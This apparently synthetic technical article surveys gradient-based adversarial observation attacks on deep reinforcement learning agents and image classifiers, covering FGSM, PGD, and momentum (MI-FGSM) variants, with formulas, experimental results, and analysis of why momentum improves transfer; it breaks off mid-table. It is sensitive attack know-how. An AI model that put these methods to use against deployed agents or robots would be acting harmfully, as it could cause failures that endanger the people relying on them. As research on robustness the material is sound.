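# Momentum and Nesterov Gradient Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents

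## What does it mean to attack an agent through its observations?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions, such as joystick moves in a video game or motor commands for a robot. The network, or agent, receives an observation describing its surroundings and outputs an action. Over many trials, training adjusts the network towards actions that earn more reward. An observation attack alters the observation without changing the game or the robot. Even alterations too small for a person to see may make a well-trained agent lose. Methods for computing these alterations came from research on image classifiers, and the simplest takes a single step along the sign of a gradient. Momentum and Nesterov attacks refine that step.

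### Agents, policies and return

An agent and its environment take turns. At each environment step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*, chooses an action *a*, and collects a reward *r*. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually written π, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. During training most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the quantity they maximise is

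$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where *T* is the last step of the episode. The observation is not the same thing as the state of the environment. In an Atari game the state is the internal memory of the emulator, and the agent gets only the picture on the screen.

The Atari agent that most attack papers start from is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven games with one architecture and one set of training parameters. A Q-value, *Q(s, a)*, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. The best possible Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

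$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where *s′* is the situation that follows. Training nudges the network's estimate of the left side towards its estimate of the right. The input is the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacked, which makes 28,224 numbers per observation. The output is one Q-value for each legal action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game, and the trained agent takes the action with the largest value.

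Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, suits tasks with continuous actions. Its network directly outputs a probability distribution over actions. For a simulated walking robot, this is typically an average torque and a spread for each joint. The observation is usually a short list of joint angles and velocities instead of a picture. A second network, the critic, estimates future return and is used only during training.

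Attacks affect these two designs differently. A DQN agent ranks a handful of actions by their Q-values, so a tiny change in those values can either make it choose a completely different action or have no effect. A PPO agent controlling a robot outputs torques instead of ranking actions, so the attacker can only push the torques away from where they should be, by a little or a lot.

### The attacker's problem

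The attacker replaces the observation *x* with *x* + η and wants the network's response to be as bad as possible, subject to a limit on the size of the perturbation η:

$$\max_{\eta}\; J(x+\eta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the action the agent would have taken, and *J* is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from that action. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry of the observation, so a budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

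*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observation attacks from attacks on the dynamics of the environment, such as changing the speed of other cars around an autonomous vehicle. An observation attack affects the world only through the agent's decision. If the attack doesn't change the action, the episode continues exactly as it would have. If it does, the agent ends up somewhere it would not otherwise have been and the next error starts from there, unlike in image classification, where misclassifying one photograph does not affect the next.

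An attacker with white-box access can read the victim network's weights and so compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker cannot read the weights and has to query the agent or work on a substitute network. An untargeted attack tries to force any action other than the agent's own choice, while a targeted attack tries to force one particular action, such as moving the paddle down.

Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked environment steps at which the action changed as the attacker wanted, and by the return under attack. A successful attack on an action doesn't always lower the return. In Pong, forcing a wrong move while the ball is travelling towards the opponent may have no effect on the score, but forcing one just before the ball reaches the agent loses a point. For a continuous controller, researchers must also decide how much change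 counts as success, because almost any perturbation changes the torque slightly.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from the assumption that, close to a given input, the loss behaves almost like a straight line. Writing *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input,

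$$J(x+\eta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \eta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the second, which is a sum over pixels of $\eta_i g_i$. Under an L∞ limit each pixel has its own allowance and spending it takes nothing from the others. The best choice for each pixel is therefore the full ε, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative:

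$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The perturbation uses only the signs of these entries, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes by the same amount as one that affects it a lot. Computing the perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The derivation also shows why tiny changes can have large effects. Take a linear function with *n* inputs whose weights have average size *m*. The sign perturbation shifts its output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. For the 28,224 inputs of a DQN and a budget of 0.001, the shift is about 28*m*. Random noise with mean zero has no expected effect on the output, because it raises the output at some pixels and lowers it at others. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks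 on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) reports this difference for a Pong agent. Uniform random noise barely affected the agent's score at magnitudes up to 0.02 and hurt it badly at 0.05, while FGSM perturbations succeeded at far smaller magnitudes.

For logistic regression the approximation is exact, and the single step is the worst perturbation that fits in the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on perturbed ones.

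Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, too, are close to linear, and that this explains why they are vulnerable to attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found evidence against it. The clean image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM still fools networks often enough to be useful, but the gradient at the clean input can become inaccurate well before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

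### Taking the gradient again

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method, and later papers mostly call it I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{\, x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\right) \right\}$$

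The step size α is a fraction of the budget. Clipping returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keeps all values within the range of a valid image. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level out of 255 per iteration and ran 20 iterations for a budget of 16 levels. The four extra iterations give a pixel time to make up lost distance if its gradient changes sign along the way. Reducing this back-and-forth is one purpose of momentum. A targeted attack replaces *y* with the desired label and puts a minus sign in front of α, so that the loss for that label falls.

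The comparison used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the classifier's top-1 accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budget, 2 levels, but increasing the budget barely reduced accuracy further until 32 levels. The iterated attack was more effective at every budget below 48 levels, and its finer perturbations left the picture intact.

I-FGSM always starts from the clean input, so it explores one path through the box of allowed perturbations, and nothing in the result tells the attacker whether another path would have ended higher. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by starting from a random point in the box, an attack they called projected gradient descent (PGD):

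$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left( x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\right) \right)$$

The projection Π moves the point to the nearest allowed perturbation. Under the L∞ norm, this is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping as before, so the random start is the only real difference from I-FGSM. The random start also lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result.

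Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers for two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much better perturbations than PGD does. Their evidence is experimental and comes from classifiers, but if the conjecture also held for agents, momentum would add little against a white-box victim once the attacker could run enough iterations. Its advantage would have to come from needing fewer iterations or from attacking networks whose parameters the attacker cannot access.

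Iterative attacks take longer to compute than FGSM. Schott and colleagues report that I-FGSM and PGD need tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes per example, while FGSM needs one. An attacker needs a new perturbation at every environment step. Atari video runs at 60 frames a second, and an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes about 15 decisions a second, so a real-time attacker has about 67 milliseconds to compute each perturbation.

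### The 2017 experiments on Atari

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, extended FGSM from classifiers to agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and with two algorithms that learn a policy directly, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, the forerunner of PPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). All the agents had the same network architecture. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights, kept at most the best three, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

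An attack on a classifier moves the prediction away from the correct label, but an agent's observations have no such label. Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent plays well and used its preferred action as the label. DQN picks the action with the largest Q-value, so most infinitesimal changes to the input do not affect its choice, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, they therefore used a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities. The agent itself still picked the action with the largest Q-value.

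They also tried three ways of limiting the perturbation, and scaled them so that the same ε meant a comparable budget:

| Norm | What it limits | The budget at ε = 0.001 for a 28,224-number observation |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any pixel | 0.001 on every pixel |
| L2 | The Euclidean length of the perturbation | A total length of 0.168 |
| L1 | The sum of all changes | 28.2, enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white |

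In many cases the L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. One grey level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on this scale, so the change is roughly a quarter of a level, and Huang and colleagues point out that the attacked and original frames are identical once converted to 8 bits. Because rounding would erase the perturbation, the attacker has to insert it inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted to decimal numbers. A tampered screen or a sticker in front of a camera could not produce it.

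At equal ε, the L1 attack reduced the agent's return the most. It changes a few pixels by large amounts, and in one Pong frame the most effective change within the budget was to draw a fake ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person watching could notice the fake ball, so the L1 attack does more damage but is less concealed.

Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN agents lost more return than TRPO and A3C agents, especially under the L∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The experiment did not isolate the cause, and some comparisons rest on very few agents (only one A3C agent for Seaquest met the selection threshold). Huang and colleagues reported return but not attack success rates, so their results do not show how many decisions the attack had to change to produce a given loss. They also found that perturbations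 computed on a different agent for the same game still did harm, though less.

### What came after

These experiments used a one-step attack, discrete actions and agents that had not been trained to resist attacks. Later work changed all three. Schott and colleagues catalogue dozens of observation attacks. These include the momentum methods, attacks that maximise the divergence between the agent's clean and perturbed action distributions, and adversaries that are reinforcement learning agents trained to lower the victim's return over a whole episode.

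FGSM and PGD remain the common baselines, and PGD, which is iterative, is not always the stronger attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested both against agents on LunarLander, a small task in which a spacecraft must land and the observation has only eight numbers. Each attack's score was the agent's return averaged over budgets up to 0.05, relative to the unattacked agent, so 1.0 means no damage. Against DQN, FGSM lowered the score to 0.793 and PGD only to 0.848. Against soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, the order reversed, with scores of 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD, this time with an L2 limit.

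Mohan and colleagues suggest that for DQN a single step is enough to change how the agent acts. The settings may also have played a part. By default their PGD takes ten steps of one tenth of the budget each, so from a clean start an input reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, whereas FGSM moves every input by the full budget in one step. Their PPO agent scored above 1.0 under attack. It had learned the task poorly, with a best average reward of 122.5 against 273.4 for DQN, and small perturbations sometimes improved its landings.

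## How does momentum change an iterated gradient-sign attack?

In I-FGSM, a pixel reverses direction whenever its gradient changes sign. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) replaced the current gradient with a running total of the gradients so far, so a single gradient of the opposite sign often does not reverse the pixel's direction. They called the method MI-FGSM, for momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, and developed it on image classifiers. They were mainly interested in transfer, the success of a perturbation computed on one network (the surrogate) against a different network whose weights the attacker cannot read.

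### The algorithm line by line

MI-FGSM takes the same inputs as I-FGSM plus a decay factor μ. From here on *T* counts the iterations of the attack and no longer the steps of an episode. The attack starts with

$$\alpha = \varepsilon/T, \qquad g_0 = 0, \qquad x_0 = x$$

and then repeats two updates for *k* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\|_1}$$

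$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The result is $x_T$. Because α is ε/*T*, a pixel that moves the same way at every iteration changes by exactly ε in total, and no pixel can change by more. The published algorithm therefore doesn't clip the perturbation to ε, though an attacker still has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. Later papers usually restore this clipping, which allows larger steps.

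The accumulator *g* holds one number per pixel. At each iteration the attacker shrinks the old total by μ and adds the new gradient, divided by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). Writing $\hat g_i$ for the normalised gradient at iteration *i*, the total is

$$g_{k+1} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \mu^{\,k-i}\, \hat g_i$$

The decay factor μ moves the attack along a scale from I-FGSM to FGSM. At μ = 0, the attack uses only the newest gradient and is I-FGSM. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three iterations ago has an eighth of the weight of the current one. At μ = 1, all gradients have equal weight, and above 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. When μ is very large, the first gradient determines nearly every sign, so the attack takes *T* small steps in one fixed direction and ends at the same point as one-step FGSM.

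The first iteration is the same as in I-FGSM because the accumulator starts empty. Momentum adds very little work to each iteration, just one addition and one stored array. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten iterations took 20.7 seconds for I-FGSM and 20.9 seconds for MI-FGSM.

### Why normalise a gradient whose size the sign will discard?

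Multiplying *g* by any positive constant leaves every sign unchanged. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum therefore produces the same perturbation, because every gradient added to *g* grows by the same factor. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the normalised entries are tiny, with an average magnitude of about 0.00004 for a 28,224-number observation.

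The size of one iteration's gradient relative to another's does matter, because the attacker adds the gradients together before taking the sign. Dong and colleagues normalise each gradient because they noticed that its size varies between iterations. The variation can be large with the usual classifier loss, which combines a softmax with cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's outputs is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector that is 1 for the label *y* and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives *y* a probability of 0.999, no entry of this difference exceeds 0.001 in size. Once the attack has pushed that probability close to zero, the entry for *y* is close to −1. Without normalisation, the late gradients could be a thousand times larger than the early ones, and the sum would be little more than the latest gradient. Dong and colleagues add that any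 norm would do in place of L1.

### Two pixels, three iterations

In this example, the attack has a budget of 6/255 and runs for three iterations, so each step is 2/255, and μ = 1. The normalised gradients for two pixels are (0.6, 0.4) in the first iteration, (0.7, −0.3) in the second and (0.6, 0.4) in the third. The table shows positions in units of 1/255.

| Iteration | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM position | Accumulator *g* | MI-FGSM position |
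|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+2, +2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+2, +2) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+4, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+4, +4) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+6, +2) | (1.9, 0.5) | (+6, +6) |

At the second iteration, I-FGSM follows the negative gradient and undoes the second pixel's first step, so that pixel ends at a third of its budget. In MI-FGSM the earlier +0.4 outweighs the −0.3, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction and ends at the limit. This outcome depends on μ, because the accumulator for this pixel at the second iteration is 0.4μ − 0.3, which is positive only if μ is above 0.75. It also depends on the normalisation. If the first raw gradient had been ten times smaller than the second, an unnormalised sum would have been 0.04 − 0.3, and the pixel would have turned back as in I-FGSM.

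For simplicity, the table uses the same third gradient for both attacks. In a real network these gradients would differ, because the attacks are at different points after the second iteration.

Momentum helps when changes in the gradient's sign are mostly noise, but it hurts when they are real. Suppose the second pixel's gradient had stayed at −0.3 for the third iteration because the loss really did fall beyond that point. I-FGSM would have ended at −2, while MI-FGSM would have reversed one iteration later and ended at +2.

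### L2 and targeted versions

For a budget on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, Dong and colleagues replace the sign with a division by the L2 norm:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\frac{g_{k+1}}{\|g_{k+1}\|_2}$$

Every step has length α, so *T* steps cannot add up to more than ε. The overall scale of *g* cancels here as well, but the proportions between pixels remain, so a pixel with a larger accumulated gradient moves further.

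A targeted attack accumulates the gradient of the loss for the desired label *y\** and steps against it:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The formula printed in the paper has *J* itself in the numerator, evidently a misprint for its gradient. Replacing the current gradient with the accumulated gradient turns any iterated gradient attack into a momentum attack. The Nesterov variant also changes the point at which the attacker measures the gradient.

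### Results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each category, that all the networks in the study classified correctly. They set ε to 16 grey levels out of 255, ran 10 iterations and used μ = 1. The table gives the share of images misclassified when the attacker computes the perturbation on Inception-v3. The last three networks in the table went through ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbed images computed on other networks to the training data.

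| Network under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-v3, three-model ensemble training | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3, four-model ensemble training | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

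Momentum adds nothing measurable against the network that the attacker can read, because I-FGSM already succeeds on every image. The experiment therefore can't show whether momentum would help a white-box attacker with a tighter budget or fewer iterations. All of the measured gain is in transfer to other networks, where MI-FGSM roughly doubles the success rate of I-FGSM. Against the adversarially trained networks, the success rate is still low after doubling.

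The L2 version behaved the same way. With an L2 budget equal to the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 16 levels, the transfer rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 was 41.0% for the one-step attack, 39.9% for the iterated attack and 67.6% for the iterated attack with momentum.

To choose μ, they swept it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on Inception-v3. The transfer rate peaked once, at about 1.0, which is consistent with μ interpolating between two weaker attacks. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the sweep with seven attacks and found that 1.0 and 1.2 worked best. They say that small values make the attack revert to I-FGSM and large ones let old gradients dominate.

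Dong and colleagues also varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10. The transfer rate of I-FGSM fell gradually as they added iterations, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. They then measured the cosine similarity between successive steps of each attack. When every pixel moves by the same amount, this equals the share of pixels that kept their direction minus the share that reversed. Averaged over the 1,000 images, it was higher for MI-FGSM throughout the attack, so fewer pixels were moving back and forth.

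Attacking several networks at once raised transfer further. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits (the outputs before the softmax) of three networks and attacked the average. When Inception-v3 was not one of the three, the perturbations still fooled it on 87.9% of images with momentum and 72.1% without. Targeted attacks transferred poorly even with six networks and a budget of 48 levels. With momentum, they succeeded between 11% and 18% of the time on ordinary networks, compared with 3% to 9% without it, and under 1% of the time on adversarially trained networks.

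The team entered this combination of momentum and ensembles in the NIPS 2017 adversarial attack competitions and won both the non-targeted and targeted contests. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set perturbation budgets between 4 and 16 levels, and ran every attack against every submitted defence. The winning non-targeted entry attacked eight networks at once, with 10 iterations and μ = 1. The result is evidence for momentum and ensembles together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

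### How large is the gain when the baseline is well tuned?

Later tests also found that momentum improves transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reran the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 and measured success rates of 27.5% for I-FGSM, 54.3% for MI-FGSM and 18.9% for PGD, which uses a random start. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks in one common setting, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 13 targets that included vision transformers and five defences. I-FGSM averaged 27.7% and MI-FGSM 38.3%, but those averages include the surrogate itself, on which both attacks score nearly 100%. Over the other 12 targets, the averages are 21.7% for I-FGSM, 33.1% for MI-FGSM and 28.7% for single-step FGSM. Momentum still helps on this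 wider set of targets, but MI-FGSM leads FGSM by less than five points.

How much momentum improves transfer depends largely on how many iterations the plain attack runs. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16 for 10,000 images and measured the average success rate on other networks, first with the usual settings and then with the best settings they found for each attack. Tuning raised the plain attack, I-FGSM, from 36.1% to 51.6%, but raised the momentum version, MI-FGSM, only from 55.6% to 56.7%, so the gap shrank from 19.5 points to 5.1. Their plots show I-FGSM transferring less well as iterations increase, with ten iterations doing worse than one, so much of the gain from tuning probably came from stopping early.

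*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a single pair of networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. I-FGSM transferred on 37.1% of images with two iterations and 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM with ten iterations transferred on 36.3%, slightly less than I-FGSM with two. A fair comparison would also use the best number of iterations for MI-FGSM, and two iterations may be too few for a reliable white-box attack. Even so, the doubling in the original table comes partly from running I-FGSM for too many iterations.

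Too many iterations also hurt MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues saw no decline with up to 10 iterations, but Tao, Dai and colleagues ran up to 20 and found that its success rate falls, though less than that of I-FGSM. Momentum makes the attack less sensitive to the number of iterations, which the attacker can't tune without access to the victim.

### Escape from poor local maxima

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain in transfer, and put more weight on the one based on the shape of the loss. Different networks learn similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, and each network has small pockets of misclassification that the others lack. An attack that greedily follows the current gradient tends to fall into such a pocket and produce a perturbation that works on only one network. Momentum, they argue, carries the attack past these pockets. They compare this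 to training, where the perturbation corresponds to the trained parameters and the surrogate to the training data. A perturbation that fits the surrogate too closely therefore generalises badly to other networks.

I-FGSM fools the surrogate every time, so "poor" here cannot mean a low loss on the surrogate. Later work usually describes the difference as sharp versus flat maxima. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes sharp maxima as places where small changes undo the attack, so that a perturbation found there depends on the details of one network, while in a flat region the loss stays high when the network changes a little. Attacks that search directly for flat regions transfer better. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one such attack, reverse adversarial perturbation, averaged 53.6%, compared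 with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

That makes flatness a plausible reason for good transfer, but it doesn't establish that momentum finds flat regions. The cosine measurement shows only that the steps are steadier, and steady steps could still lead to a sharp maximum.

There are also reasons to doubt that the word "escape" fits. In ordinary gradient descent with momentum, a method Boris Polyak published in 1964, the step is proportional to the accumulated velocity. When successive gradients agree, the velocity grows and can carry the search over a small hump. MI-FGSM discards the size of the velocity and moves each pixel by α per iteration, however large *g* has become. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) raises this point and concludes that it is unclear whether the faster convergence and avoidance of local optima known from ordinary momentum still hold, even for simple convex problems. Momentum still affects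 the direction of the step, because the larger the accumulated total for a pixel, the more opposing gradient it takes to reverse it.

A simpler reading is that momentum averages out noise. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) measured the similarity of successive gradients during an attack. It was close to zero before momentum had built up, so the early steps went in nearly unrelated directions, and it rose and settled after a few iterations. The paper proposes running the attack for a few iterations, keeping the accumulator, and restarting from the clean image. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five preliminary iterations and found that it raised the average transfer of MI-FGSM from 55.6% to 60.7%. They also tried filling the accumulator with gradients from randomly chosen points around the image, which raised it to 64.4%. Both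 changes give the attack a better average direction at the start but no new way to escape a maximum later, which suggests that a good share of the benefit comes from averaging.

### Longer perturbations under the same limit

Dong and colleagues briefly mention the other explanation, that steadier steps increase the L2 norm of the perturbation, which may help transfer. In the two-pixel example, both attacks have the same limit of 6/255 per pixel, but the perturbation's L2 norm is 6.3/255 for I-FGSM and 8.5/255 for MI-FGSM, about a third larger.

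Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm*, examined this explanation with seven attacks, four surrogates and nine victim networks. They measured the root mean square change per pixel. Under a limit of 16 levels, PGD typically produced a change of about 7 and PGD with momentum about 12. They then intervened on the size in two ways:

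- They added a term to the loss that rewards longer perturbations and stopped each attack at the same surrogate loss as before. Transfer rose in every case.
- They stopped each attack when the average change reached 15. Almost all the attacks then transferred equally well.

An earlier comparison in the same paper supports this. When every attack stopped at the same surrogate loss, momentum produced smaller perturbations than plain gradient descent and transferred worse. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) also found that transfer correlates closely with the perturbation's L2 norm, and that increasing the L2 norm at a fixed L∞ limit improves transfer.

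There is strong evidence that perturbation size matters, but equalising the average size at 15 is not a very decisive test. The limit is 16, so an average change of 15 leaves nearly every pixel at or near the limit, and the attacks can differ in little except the signs of their changes. Comparing them at 7 or 12, the average sizes they normally reach, would be more informative.

Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation either. FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16 levels, so no perturbation within the limit can be longer, yet it fooled Inception-v4 on only 28.2% of images, against 48.8% for MI-FGSM. In the L2 experiments, the one-step attack also uses the full length allowed, but the momentum attack still had a higher success rate, 67.6% against 41.0%. FGSM lacks a good direction because it takes its gradient only at the clean image. I-FGSM corrects its direction but loses much of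 its length by moving back and forth. MI-FGSM produces a reasonably long perturbation in a reasonably good direction.

The extra length makes the perturbation more visible. Tao, Long and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them and is higher when the sets look more different. With a limit of 8 levels and a ResNet-34 surrogate, the FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM, while transfer to Inception-v3 rose from 20.6% to 36.8%. The added visibility doesn't matter to an attacker bound only by the L∞ limit, but it might matter to one who has to avoid a person's notice.

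### What the sign step takes away

The most recent work examines the algorithm's last step, which takes the sign of the accumulated gradient and, as in FGSM, discards how strongly each pixel affects the loss. Yin and colleagues tried replacing momentum with Adam, an optimiser that divides each pixel's accumulated gradient by the root of its accumulated square. The divisor is always positive, so it doesn't change the sign, and the attack moves in the same direction as MI-FGSM. They had to remove the sign step for Adam to make any difference, and then raised transfer to Inception-v4 from 54.3% to 60.7%.

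Tao, Dai and colleagues restate the sign step as an ordinary gradient step with an unusual step size. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so for pixel *i*

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\; g_i$$

and α/|*g*ᵢ| is the step size. Standard convergence proofs for gradient methods require step sizes that shrink over time. This one grows as the gradient approaches zero, which is exactly what happens near a maximum. The attack therefore can't settle and keeps jumping from one side to the other. Momentum dampens the fluctuation, because a sum of gradients varies less than a single one, but in their measurements the step sizes in MI-FGSM still showed no decline.

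Their remedy is to keep the accumulator but never let a pixel's step size increase, by using the smaller of the new value and the previous one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten iterations, this raised MI-FGSM's transfer rate from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3. On PiT, a vision transformer, the rate rose only from 23.1% to 23.3%. They also prove that the corrected attack converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

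The proof assumes that the loss is concave inside the box and uses an outer step size that shrinks with each iteration. The experiments instead use a constant outer step size of two to four times ε/*T*, with the multiple chosen by a search. Steps that large let pixels reach the limit sooner, so the improvement may come partly from longer perturbations.

Tao, Long and colleagues tried a related correction called AdaMI, which divides the accumulator by a running average of its past size instead of taking the sign. On their plots, it increased the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM did. Transfer to Inception-v3 improved by only 1.6 points, from 36.8% to 38.4%, and the FID rose from 30.3 to 34.6. Adding momentum to I-FGSM had gained 16.2 points on the same pair of networks. If momentum helped mainly by optimising the surrogate's loss more efficiently, AdaMI should have improved transfer more.

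## What changes when the target is a policy instead of an image classifier?

MI-FGSM needs only a loss and its gradient with respect to the input, so the update rule works unchanged on an agent. The loss is harder to choose, because an agent has no correct label and its outputs may be Q-values or torques instead of class probabilities. An agent also keeps earlier frames in memory, which limits what the attacker can change, and acts on a fixed schedule, which limits how many iterations fit before the next decision.

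### The agent's own action as the label

Kos and Song, like Huang and colleagues, used the agent's preferred action as the label. An iterated attack has to compute this label once, on the clean observation, and reuse it at every iteration. If the attacker recomputed it each time, the attack would start pushing the agent away from the wrong action once the agent had switched to it, and could restore the original choice.

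Some agents make several choices at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) covers an agent that directs troops in a battle and whose output has three parts. The attack uses the highest-scoring option in each part as that part's label.

An attack on a policy uses the agent's own choice of action as the label, and that action may not be the best one. Suppose the network's Q-values for moving up, staying and moving down are 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0, but the true returns are 2.0, 4.8 and 1.0. An untargeted attack will most easily flip the choice from up to staying. This counts as a successful attack, even though the agent's return rises by 2.8. Such flips may explain part of the odd result for the poorly trained PPO agent on LunarLander. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by attacking only agents that scored within 80% of the best score at the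 end of training.

### Cross-entropy and the size of the Q-values

Write $a^*$ for the preferred action and $Q_a(x)$ for the network's output for action *a*. The usual loss turns the outputs into probabilities with a softmax and takes the cross-entropy against the label:

$$J(x, a^*) = -\log p_{a^*}(x), \qquad p_a(x) = \frac{e^{Q_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b(x)}}$$

For an agent that already outputs action probabilities, such as A3C, the attacker uses those directly. The gradient of the loss is

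$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{a \neq a^*} p_a\,(\nabla_x Q_a - \nabla_x Q_{a^*})$$

Each alternative action therefore pulls on the perturbation in proportion to its probability. Those probabilities depend on the scale of the Q-values, which depends on the scale of the rewards. If a game paid ten times as many points for everything, all the Q-values would be ten times larger and the best action would be the same, but the softmax would be much more lopsided:

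| Q-values of three actions | Probability of the preferred action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.7 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |
| 20, 19, 17 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 200, 190, 170 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10⁻¹³ |
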